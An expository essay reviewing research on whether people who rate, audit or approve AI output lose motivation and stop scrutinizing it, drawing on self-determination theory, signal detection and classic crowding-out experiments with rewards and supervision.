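# Why human reviewers of AI output may stop scrutinizing as their intrinsic motivation fades

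## What do reviewers of AI output do, and what could keep them at it?

Human review of AI output means rating, checking, approving or auditing what AI systems produce. Developers depend on it to train their models and catch errors, and in some fields the law requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Reviewers include paid crowdworkers, university tutors, radiologists and software developers. Their judgments are useful only if they look closely, but much of what they review is repetitive and mostly correct. Psychologists have long argued that interest in a task can fade, and that pay or supervision can make it fade faster, an effect known as crowding out. It is less clear whether this happens to reviewers, and whether they stop looking closely when it does. Researchers have only recently begun to study reviewers' motivation,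 so much of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of work.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with a background in computer science or psychology checked whether an AI model had graded student answers correctly. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human check. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

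Suppose the AI had graded 80 of the 82 answers correctly. One reviewer checks each answer against the sample solution, while another glances at the stack and approves every grade. The second reviewer is right about 80 of the 82 grades, or nearly 98%. The careful reviewer might even score lower by wrongly disputing a few correct grades. Both return a complete stack, but only the careful reviewer did anything that could have caught the two wrong grades.

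Scrutiny here means checking that could reveal an error if there were one. Perfunctory review means completing the steps without any such checking. A reviewer's effort or speed doesn't determine which of the two they are doing. Someone who spends an hour reading the stack for handwriting and tone is still reviewing the grades perfunctorily. A fast reviewer who knows where the AI tends to go wrong and checks those places is scrutinizing part of the stack. Some of the participants preferred to work this way, looking for undeserved points or concentrating on borderline cases.

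The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly judges oversight by its results, counting it as effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard works for a whole arrangement over time but less well for a single batch, because a careful check of 82 correct grades is still a real check even though it changes nothing.

### The jobs

Raters score or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model on these judgments, called human feedback, to teach it what people want. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and collected 35,613 judgments from them. Each rater saw one item at a time, chose an answer and reported confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers took the most common answer among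 three raters as the verdict. They were studying oversight rather than training a model, but the routine is close to the one that produces training data. When raters make mistakes in training data, the harm appears later, in the model, which may learn to produce answers that only look good.

Auditors read records after the fact. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tutors at a German university who, over three months, read chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. On top of teaching and grading, each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor found a bad explanation, the student had already read it, so the tutor's comment could usually only improve later answers.

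Other reviewers check a piece of work before somebody relies on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a particular patient. A developer reads AI-written code and decides whether to add it to the product. These reviewers often used to do the writing themselves, so they know how to spot a mistake and perhaps also have a reason to resent the new job.

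Some reviewers approve the actions of an agent, an AI system that pursues a task through a series of steps, such as running commands or sending messages. The people who deploy an agent may require it to get permission for some of these steps. The reviewer then has to decide on the spot, often with little context. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues describe a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and they argue that a gate provides no oversight when passing it is routine.

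Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where people look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, where they enforce rules and contracts. A hospital may need all of these at once, and people higher up often depend on records made by those below them. If the first review is perfunctory, those records can look clean even when the outputs have problems.

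This is roughly why a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats human judgment as a bottleneck. The aim of alignment is to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgments enter at every stage: people curate the data, state the preferences from which models learn, audit the systems and oversee them at work. AI systems produce ever more behaviour to monitor, some of it beyond what an unaided person can assess, while the supply of human judgment does not grow in step. The paper names five bottlenecks:

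- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- limits on what people can verify without expertise

Motivation is not on the list, but it probably belongs with attention, since an observer can easily confuse how much attention people have with how much they are willing to give. Three of the same researchers come closer to the issue of motivation in a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. In it, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues warn that people "satisfice", meaning they stop searching once an option seems good enough, and that this distorts the feedback developers use to train AI systems.

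### Catching errors and raising false alarms

A reviewer can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer calls errors. Both depend partly on the reviewer's threshold, which is how much evidence they require before calling something an error.

These terms come from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same scheme for AI models that oversee other models. The point of the theory is to separate the threshold from sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones at all. In the standard model the evidence for good and for bad outputs follows two overlapping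 bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their peaks:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

A change in threshold alone can greatly reduce the number of errors a reviewer finds. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% finds 16 of the errors and wrongly flags 49 good answers. This reviewer's sensitivity is about 2.5. If the same reviewer demands enough extra evidence to lower the false alarm rate to 1%, and sensitivity stays the same, the catch rate drops to about 56%. The reviewer then finds about 11 errors and wrongly flags about 10 good answers.

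That could be a sensible change, and a reviewer who rarely objects is not necessarily careless. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 2% of answers are wrong, a reviewer should flag an answer only when the evidence is at least 49 times likelier to come from a bad answer than from a good one (98 divided by 2). A miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm to justify flagging an answer on evidence equally likely to come from either.

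If our reviewer instead goes back to the original threshold but reads only half of the answers and approves the rest unread, both rates halve, the catch rate to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. Raising the threshold cut false alarms by four fifths but catches by less than a third. In principle, someone who knows which answers were wrong could therefore tell a stricter standard of evidence from a habit of not reading, but in ordinary review work usually nobody knows.

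Shi and colleagues chose tasks with reliable reference answers, so they could tell when raters were right. Their results show that overall accuracy can stay about the same while raters catch fewer of the model's errors. They compared raters working alone with raters who had help from an AI model, which provided either a short list of candidate answers or a set of subtasks it had mostly filled in. Overall accuracy was 62.5% alone, 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the subtasks. On the questions that the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. Overall accuracy changed little because raters with help agreed with the model more often when it was right.

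One of the tasks was to judge detailed plans for an AI agent. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the list, and 84.9% with the subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. They objected less often to both safe and unsafe plans, which could be because they had a higher threshold for objecting or because they read less. The result bears directly on the question because these raters were reviewing AI output. But Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish that the help caused the difference, and they did not set out to measure motivation.

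### Where motivation comes in

A low catch rate can have causes unrelated to how much a reviewer cares. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to sort these causes. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power.** The person can change something that matters, for instance by overriding a grade or halting an agent. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power.
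- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes being able to keep their attention on the job.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

Sterz and colleagues treat motivation as part of having fitting intentions. They argue that someone unwilling to make the effort does not oversee effectively, even with the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. They would say the same of the reviewer who ticks all 82 sheets out of indifference.

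Loss of motivation is harder to separate from loss of self-control than the list suggests. Sterz and colleagues also imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, which they treat as a failure of self-control. Psychologists have found a related effect, the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare events over minutes or hours of watching. A reviewer who has stopped caring and one who cares but drifts off will miss the same errors, but giving the second a better reason to care may not help much. However, Sterz and colleagues also list motivation as supporting self-control and epistemic access, because a motivated person works harder at paying attention and staying informed.

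Blame also depends on why a reviewer misses errors. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an indifferent reviewer who meets them is ineffective but still answerable for missed errors. If the job itself makes sustained attention impossible, the reviewer no longer meets the self-control condition and is much less responsible. This is a conceptual argument, not an experimental result, but it is a reason not to attribute every missed error to a lapse of motivation.

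The conditions can also affect one another. The statistics tutors had rather little causal power, because the researchers used their comments only once, to revise the assistant's instructions. Halfway through the term, before that revision, one tutor said of the comments that tutors "don't know whether it helps". People in that position might well lose the will to comment carefully, and the best-known theory of work motivation gives a reason to expect it.

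### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1985, is mainly about what kind of motivation a person has, while many other theories are about how much. Deci and Ryan hold that motivation lasts, and that people do better work, when the work meets three needs. Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own will, competence is the sense of being effective, and relatedness is the sense of connection to other people. They regard these as needs that everyone has, rather than preferences that vary from person to person. The tutor who cannot see whether the comments help has little sense of competence, even if the comments are good.

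The kinds of motivation range from none at all, through outside pressure, to interest in the task itself. The names and definitions below follow *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026), and the grading check illustrates them.

| Kind | Why the person does the task | How it might look in a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | No real intention to do it | Ticks the sheets without knowing what the check is for |
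| External regulation | To get a reward or avoid a punishment | Checks because a supervisor may look at the stack |
| Introjected regulation | To protect their self-esteem | Checks because skipping would bring guilt |
| Identified regulation | Because it seems important | Checks because a wrong grade is unfair to a student |
| Integrated regulation | Because it is part of who they are | Checks because a fair teacher does |
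| Intrinsic motivation | Because it is interesting or enjoyable | Checks because hunting for the AI's mistakes is fun |

Internalized motivation covers the identified and integrated kinds, in which a person accepts the purpose of a task as their own, even if the task is dull. Introjection is a halfway case, since the pressure now comes from within the person but still feels like pressure. People don't have to go through these kinds in order, and in the right conditions they can accept a task's purpose from the start.

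Gagné and Deci (2005), in *Self-determination theory and work motivation*, use nursing to show how internalized motivation differs from outside pressure. Bathing patients is not interesting, but a nurse who values the patients' comfort and understands what the bath is for can do it willingly and carefully. Unlike outside pressure, internalized motivation gets the work done even when the boss isn't watching. That matters a great deal for review, because a supervisor can see that a reviewer has finished but can't easily see whether the reviewer examined the output.

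Reviewers who lose interest in the work may still care about doing it well. A reviewer may find the first fifty AI answers fascinating and the next five thousand tedious, but keep reading carefully because a bad answer would hurt someone. Research on other kinds of work gives this some support. Gagné and Deci report that internalized motivation predicts behaviour better than interest does when the activity is dull and takes discipline. Two decades later, a review of workplace research by Gagné and colleagues cites a meta-analysis in which intrinsic motivation was the best predictor of almost every work outcome except performance. Seeing the work as important predicted performance better than enjoying it did, and external regulation made a negligible difference. These are associations across many occupations, and good performers may come to see their work as important because they are good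 at it. Still, the findings cast some doubt on the idea that scrutiny lasts exactly as long as interest does.

There is also experimental evidence that people can take on the purpose of a boring task. *Facilitating Internalization* (Deci, Eghrari and colleagues, 1994) starts from the claim that people are inclined to internalize uninteresting but important activities. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers varied whether participants heard a meaningful reason for the task, whether the experimenter acknowledged that they might find it dull, and whether the instructions stressed choice over control. Each of these increased internalization, measured by how long people kept at the task once they were free to stop and by what they said about it afterwards.

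Among participants with two or three of the supports, those who spent more time on the task also tended to value it more and feel freer while doing it. Among participants with one or none, those who spent more time valued it less and felt less free, which looks like introjection, or persistence out of guilt. The participants were not reviewing AI output, and Deci and colleagues measured persistence rather than errors caught. A person can keep working on a task without paying close attention to it.

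Interest can draw reviewers to the work they enjoy, which isn't necessarily where errors are more common. Some of the people who checked the AI's grades liked to concentrate on the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, and the tutors, once they had a filter for choosing conversations, valued being able to pick the stimulating ones. A reviewer who cares about the students has a reason to read the tedious conversations too.

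The kind of motivation a reviewer has probably matters more for some review tasks than for others. Gagné and Deci argue that autonomous motivation, which includes both interest and internalized purpose, works better than pressure on tasks that require judgment and flexible thinking, but that the two work about equally well on tasks with a set procedure. Comparing a number with an answer key is close to a set procedure. Deciding whether an agent's unfamiliar plan is safe, or whether a chat left a student with the wrong idea, requires judgment, and a reviewer who works only under pressure seems more likely to finish that kind of review without thinking it through.

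## Do rewards and supervision drive out interest in a task?

A supervisor who wants more careful checking can offer a bonus for it or watch reviewers more closely. Either might crowd out a reviewer's own interest in catching mistakes, leaving it weaker than before. Until about 1970, psychologists generally assumed that motives roughly add up, so a reviewer who already enjoys catching mistakes would gain a second reason to look for them. The evidence comes from students solving puzzles, children drawing, parents collecting their children from day care and players in economic games, not from people reviewing AI output.

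### Puzzles, headlines and felt-tip pens

Deci began this line of research as a doctoral student. His 1971 paper, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, reports two laboratory experiments with 24 students each and a field experiment with eight.

In the first experiment, students worked on Soma puzzles, which involve fitting blocks together into various shapes, on three separate days. Halfway through each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do nothing, and an observer they didn't know about timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Deci used this time as his measure of intrinsic motivation, since nobody was asking or paying them to continue.

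In the second session, half of the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them that the money had run out. They spent less of the break on puzzles than they had in the first session, and their time on puzzles also fell relative to that of the students who were never paid. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, concede that the difference was only marginally significant and that the experiment was far too small by modern standards. Their concession carries some weight because one of them, Richard Ryan, developed self-determination theory with Deci.

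In the field experiment, two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper. One team earned an extra 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team hardly improved and tended to miss work more often, while the other team kept getting faster. Deci took faster work as a sign of greater interest. Speed would be a poor measure of interest in review, where a bored person may well speed up.

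In his third experiment, Deci used the puzzles again but replaced the money with praise. Students who failed to finish a puzzle heard that it was very hard and that they had been doing well. The praised students' interest held steady over the three sessions, while interest declined among students who got no praise.

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett's *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973) reports what is probably the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers chose nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew to win a certificate, some got the same certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. The certificate reduced later interest only in the children who had drawn to win it. When the pens were put out again during free play a week or two later, those children spent about 9% of their time with them, compared with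 about 17% for the children who had got nothing and 18% for those who had got the surprise.

Supervision had a similar effect in a 1975 experiment by Lepper and Greene, *Turning Play into Work*. Children who believed an adult was watching them on camera while they did a puzzle showed less interest in it later, whether or not they had expected a reward.

Deci and Ryan explain these results with cognitive evaluation theory, which later became part of self-determination theory. They hold that a reward, a deadline or a supervisor's visit can affect interest in two ways. It can feel controlling, so that people come to see the reward as their reason for doing the task. It can also be informative, supporting people's sense of competence by showing them that they are good at the task. Interest falls if the controlling effect is stronger for that person, and holds or rises if the informative effect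 is stronger. A surprise certificate can't have been the reason for drawing, so it doesn't reduce interest, and praise is mostly informative. Paying a dollar per puzzle has both effects, but the controlling effect seems to have been stronger in Deci's experiment.

Deci's experiments tested whether people stayed interested in a task after the pay had stopped. He never denied that pay gets people to work while it lasts. Most reviewers continue to be paid, so to worry about them we need some reason to think that a reward or control can backfire while it is still in force.

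### Fines, small payments and distrust

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998, published 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay on. They counted the late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the twelve weeks of fines, lateness at those six centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine.

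Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Parents had also never been sure what would happen if they kept coming late, and they learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels.

The effect of a fine seems to depend on how it is set up. When a French city later began fining parents for lateness, it saw no such rise in the first year. The city had involved parents in the planning and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The amount depended on the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude persistent offenders as a last resort.

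The Haifa parents seem to have stopped feeling an obligation that they had accepted as their own. That is closer to internalized motivation than to intrinsic motivation, because hardly anyone collects a child on time for fun. This is arguably the more worrying result for review work, since a lot of checking is dull and depends on people who think it ought to be done properly.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, also from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini tried out small payments. They paid 160 students a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who got only the fee answered about 28 correctly on average. With an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer the average dropped to about 23, and with one or three shekels it rose to between 34 and 35. In a second experiment, 180 pupils aged about 16 went from door to door in pairs to collect money for charity. Pairs who worked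 for nothing brought back about 239 shekels on average, those promised 1% of the amount they collected brought back 154, and those promised 10% brought back 219. (The researchers paid the commission themselves, so it didn't come out of the donations.)

On the test, decent pay more than offset any motivation it displaced. Among the collectors, who were working for a cause, even those on the higher commission performed slightly worse than the volunteers. Performance also varied far more between individuals than between payment groups. Decision Science News quotes a comparison of the test scores in which the median students of any two groups were at most 13 answers apart. Within each of the two better-paid groups, the best and worst students were as many as 34 answers apart.

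Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested control by itself in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their game, an "agent" has 120 points and decides how many to pass to a "principal", who receives double the amount. The principal can first require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, or set no minimum. Each agent said in advance how much they would pass on in either case.

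When the minimum was 5, agents passed on an average of 12 points if the principal required it and 25 if the principal did not. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23. At 20 they were nearly equal, partly because such a high minimum forces the least generous agents to give more. Many agents said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents passed on considerably more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to require it, which suggests that the distrust mattered more than the limit on their freedom.

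A reward can carry a message too. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model an employer who knows more than the worker about how unpleasant a task is. In a simplified version of the model, the worker does the task if

V + b ≥ E(c | b)

where V is what the task is worth to the worker without a bonus, b is the bonus, and E(c | b) is how costly the worker expects the task to be after seeing the size of the bonus. An employer has more reason to offer a bonus when the task is unpleasant, so the worker is right to take a large one as bad news.

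Suppose a task is worth 10 to a worker who expects it to cost 8, so the worker would do it without pay. When the employer offers a bonus of 5, the worker concludes that the task is worse than it looked and now expects a cost of 12. The task and bonus together are worth 15, so the worker still does it. Next week the bonus is gone, but the worker still expects a cost of 12 for a task worth 10, and refuses. The model therefore produces Deci's result without assuming that the worker feels controlled. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to a manager who knows more about the worker's abilities than the worker does. A bonus or close supervision can then reveal the manager's low opinion of the worker.

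The two explanations make different predictions about experienced people. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans learns nothing about the job from the size of a bonus, so in Bénabou and Tirole's model a bonus shouldn't change the radiologist's view of the task. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that it still could if the bonus felt controlling. Under both explanations, however, even an expert can learn from a new monitoring system that the hospital doesn't trust them.

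### Two readings of a hundred experiments

By the early 1990s, about a hundred experiments had followed Deci's, with mixed results. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled them in a 1994 meta-analysis and found that rewards overall made almost no difference to intrinsic motivation. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they replied to their critics that rewards did harm only under narrow conditions that were easy to avoid. Roughly, the reward had to be tangible, promised in advance and unrelated to how well people did.

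In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan published a meta-analysis of their own, covering 128 experiments. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) reviewed it in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* and called Cameron and Pierce's analysis seriously flawed. The table gives the average effects from the 1999 analysis, first on how long people chose to continue the task and then on how interesting they said it was.

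| Reward | Effect on time freely spent | Effect on stated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Tangible, unexpected | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Tangible, expected, whether or not people do the task | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Tangible, expected, for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible, expected, for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible, expected, for quality | −0.28 | −0.01 |

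Effects are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person chose to spend less time on the task than about two thirds of the unrewarded people. The figures for unexpected rewards and for rewards that didn't depend on doing the task are too close to zero, or come from too few experiments, to show an effect in either direction.

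The dispute was partly about which rewards to average together. Tangible rewards had a combined effect of −0.34 on the time people freely spent on the task, and praise had an effect of +0.33. Averaging the two in similar proportions gives a result near zero, even though each has an effect. Cameron and Pierce also reported praise and tangible rewards separately, and they too found that praise helped, so the two sides agreed more on the details than their main conclusions suggest.

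They also treated dull tasks differently. Cameron and Pierce included experiments in which the task was boring from the start, while Deci, Koestner and Ryan left these out of their main analysis, reasoning that a reward can't destroy interest that isn't there. Both choices are defensible. An employer who wants to know what rewards do across all kinds of work needs the boring tasks in the average, but they aren't needed to find out whether crowding out exists.

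Pay for quality was the hardest reward to study because it also tells people that they did well, which is a kind of praise. Experiments that compare paid people with a group that gets neither money nor feedback measure the combined effect of both. When the comparison group gets the same good feedback without the money, the experiment isolates the effect of the money, which then looks worse. In most of these experiments, everyone in the paid group received the full reward. In the few where people received less and could tell from the amount that they had fallen short, the 1999 analysis found an effect of −0.88 on time freely spent on the task, by far the worst result for any kind of reward. Pay for quality in an ordinary job is more like these few experiments, because some people will always fall short.

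The praise experiments are the most direct test of cognitive evaluation theory. Testing the theory requires a way to tell whether a reward is controlling or informative without first seeing its effect on interest. A few experimenters therefore kept the praise but varied the wording, telling some people that they had done well and others that they had done well, just as they should. The first wording raised intrinsic motivation by 0.66 and the second lowered it by 0.44. These figures come from only a few experiments, but they are hard to explain if praise is simply pleasant.

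Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce returned to the question in 2001 with an analysis of 145 experiments, under a title that called the pervasive harm of rewards a myth. They now separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They found that rewards increased the time people freely spent on dull tasks, but did harm on interesting tasks when the rewards were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. These findings are close to those in the table. The main remaining disagreements were about pay for quality, which they found harmless or even helpful, and about how often the harmful conditions occur outside a laboratory. A flat payment for each finished item, which is a common way to pay people for small online tasks, seems to meet those conditions.

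Oddly, the effects on stated interest are also much smaller than those on behaviour. People who had been paid for the quality of their work later spent less time on the task but said they liked it just as much. They may have lost interest without noticing, or they may have been just as interested and stopped for some other reason.

### Repetitions and field tests

Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky found evidence for another reason in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement* (2017). They followed people's choices for longer after a temporary reward ended. People did less of the task at first, as in Deci's experiments, but then returned to their earlier level or rose above it. Goswami and Urminsky conclude that people wanted a break after working for the reward and hadn't lost interest. An eight-minute observation could easily end before the break did.

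Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests. They object that experimenters typically didn't report a full set of performance measures, some of which might have counted against crowding out. They then ran a field experiment with students who were willing to taste and evaluate cookies without pay. As in Deci's design, they offered pay in the first session and unexpectedly withdrew it in the second. They found no crowding out, even though they had picked the task because people enjoy it. Evaluating cookies is closer to rating AI answers than solving a block puzzle is, although cookies presumably stay enjoyable for longer.

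Attempts to replicate Falk and Kosfeld's result have had mixed success. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with a total of 476 participants. They mostly found that the minimum reduced motivation slightly, usually not enough to cancel its benefit. Other experimenters have reproduced the original pattern. One of those experiments let the players make an informal agreement first, and the loss of motivation disappeared when the minimum bound both of them.

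Rewards and supervision therefore do seem to crowd out interest, but less reliably than the classic experiments suggest. The average laboratory effects are moderate, and much of them may be a temporary reaction to a reward ending. The evidence that control backfires while it is in force is weaker, and whether it does depends on how people interpret the control.

### Who has interest to lose

A reward can only crowd out interest that already exists, so Lepper and his colleagues chose children who liked to draw, and Deci chose puzzles that students found absorbing. Reviewers differ greatly in how much interest they start with. A radiologist may enjoy finding what the AI missed, and a developer may take pride in spotting a subtle bug. They could lose some of that interest if their employer starts paying them per item or logging how long they spend on each one. A rater who signed up on an online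 marketplace to earn money, and who finds the work dull from the first item, has little or no interest to lose.

Pay also means different things to the rater and the expert. The rater took the job for the pay, so it can hardly change how they see the task. But a new bonus for each error found may suggest to the expert that the hospital thinks they weren't looking for errors before.

This is an inference from other kinds of work, and the line between the two groups isn't sharp. Some paid raters enjoy the work, at least for a while, and some experts dislike checking AI output from the start. The cookie experiment also shows that people can stay interested in a task they enjoy after being paid for it and then losing the pay. The Haifa parents had no interest in punctuality itself, yet they came late more often once they were fined for it. A rater who finds the work tedious but feels obliged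 to do it carefully, because bad answers hurt people, could also lose that sense of obligation, for instance by coming to see a small deduction for each missed error as the price of carelessness.

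## What does the theory predict for people who check AI output, and do experiments agree?

According to self-determination theory, a job can reduce people's motivation even without bonuses, fines or supervisors if it gives them little say in what they do, little sign that they are good at it, or little contact with anyone who benefits. Checking AI output can do all three. No experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence, in which these conditions reduce reviewers' motivation and the reviewers then miss errors in AI output. Several have tested parts of it, mostly by asking people to judge, approve or copy AI-written text.

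### What should happen to reviewers

*On the Application of Motivation Theory to Human Factors/Ergonomics* (Szalma, 2014) applies the theory to people who operate and monitor machines. Szalma complains that designers had usually taken the operator's motivation for granted or left it to management. People who monitor automated systems generally want to do well, and often know that their own safety depends on it, yet they still get bored, tired and stressed. Szalma blames the technology's design more than the people, and lists conditions that support or frustrate each of the three needs. The list comes from research in other settings, so applying it to reviewers is an inference.

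Reviewers lose autonomy because the AI has already made most of the choices, such as the diagnosis, the wording or the plan, and they can only say yes or no. Szalma lists lack of choice, deadlines and surveillance among the things that frustrate the needs, and all three are common in review work. A reviewer whose veto can really stop an agent may feel in charge. But Szalma insists that the autonomy has to be real, so a veto that nobody expects the reviewer to use probably won't help.

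To feel competent, people need to see that their work succeeds. The reviewer in the earlier example, who finds 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers and wrongly flags 49 good answers, raises 65 objections and, without feedback, has no idea which were right. If the model improves until only two answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer finds one or two errors and still raises about 50 false alarms. The reviewer is just as skilled but now has almost no evidence of it. Feedback might even make the reviewer feel less competent, because it would show that nearly every objection was mistaken.

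Relatedness suffers when a reviewer's work seems to involve no other person. A developer who reviews a colleague's code is also teaching the colleague, and may get thanks or an argument in return. When an AI wrote the code, there is no colleague to teach. The people who will use the output could provide that connection instead, as the students perhaps did for the statistics tutors, but an online rater often doesn't know who will read an answer or whether anyone will.

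None of this should ruin a reviewer's performance right away. Szalma notes that people compensate fairly well for poorly designed systems, but fatigue and stress limit how long they can do so. Engagement should therefore fall first, then effort, and finally the share of errors caught. The table lists the expected signs.

| What the job lacks | At once | After weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Choice (autonomy) | Reviewers feel that the output isn't theirs and add fewer comments that nobody required. The catch rate hardly changes. | Reviewers do what the procedure demands and no more. They miss errors that the procedure doesn't point to. |
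| Catches and feedback (competence) | Little changes, because new reviewers still expect to find something. | Reviewers doubt that looking makes a difference and look more briefly. They miss subtle errors first. |
| An author or user in view (relatedness) | The task seems less important and reviewers volunteer less. The catch rate hardly changes. | Reviewers care less about what a miss would do. They miss errors that would hurt someone but break no rule. |

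The catch rate could also fall over time because errors are rare or reviewers' attention tires, so a fall alone wouldn't support the theory. A better test would give some reviewers more choice, better feedback or more contact with users while keeping the error rate and hours the same. If the theory is right, those reviewers should catch more errors than the others.

Szalma doubts that designers can make most such work interesting, and suggests that they aim for identified regulation, in which people accept the purpose of the work. In the dull task that Deci, Eghrari and colleagues got people to internalize in 1994, participants watched a screen for a small dot of light that appeared now and then in random places, which is quite like waiting for a rare error. But as Szalma points out, the researchers didn't report how many dots people spotted.

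Later work by Szalma and others did measure detection in tasks of this kind. *Performance In Vigilance Tasks Is Related To Both State And Contextual Motivation* (Dewar, Fraulini and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with more self-reported intrinsic motivation had more hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests greater sensitivity and not just more willingness to report a signal. *Motivational Correlates Of Vigilance Task Engagement* (2017) reports that, among 200 participants, intrinsic motivation was also associated with greater engagement before and after the task. These links fit the theory, although people may also enjoy a detection task because they find it easy. The participants were watching for signals in a laboratory, not reviewing AI output.

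### An AI author in place of a human one

The cleanest test of how AI authorship affects a reviewer's motivation would keep the output the same and change only what people believe about its source. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports such a test, run in early 2025 with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands from nationally representative survey panels.

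Participants read that many people drink too little water and that their task was to help choose a slogan for a health campaign. They rated how meaningful the task was on a seven-point scale, then judged three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. Everyone judged the same slogans, but about half were told that a marketing professional had written them, and the rest that AI-powered marketing software had. Afterwards they rated the meaning of the task again, said how much they trusted that kind of author to write good slogans, and could suggest a slogan of their own.

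Nikolova and her co-authors did not predict the direction of the label's effect. People might feel more needed when a machine has written the slogans, because a human then has to make sure the result is good. Or they might feel that the AI has done the important part and left them only routine checks. Self-determination theory is compatible with both reactions, depending on how people see their role, so it is rather easy to fit to a result afterwards.

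On average, the AI label made the task seem slightly less meaningful. The effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, so the two groups' ratings almost completely overlapped. It was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two countries' samples.

A larger change had nothing to do with AI. Dutch participants who believed that a human had written the slogans also found the task less meaningful afterwards, by about 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. The AI label lowered the rating by only about another 0.07 points. In the American sample the two figures were closer, at about 0.13 and 0.10. Judging three slogans may have been enough to make the task seem less worthwhile than it had sounded. But no group skipped the judging, so people may also just give a lower rating the second time they are asked.

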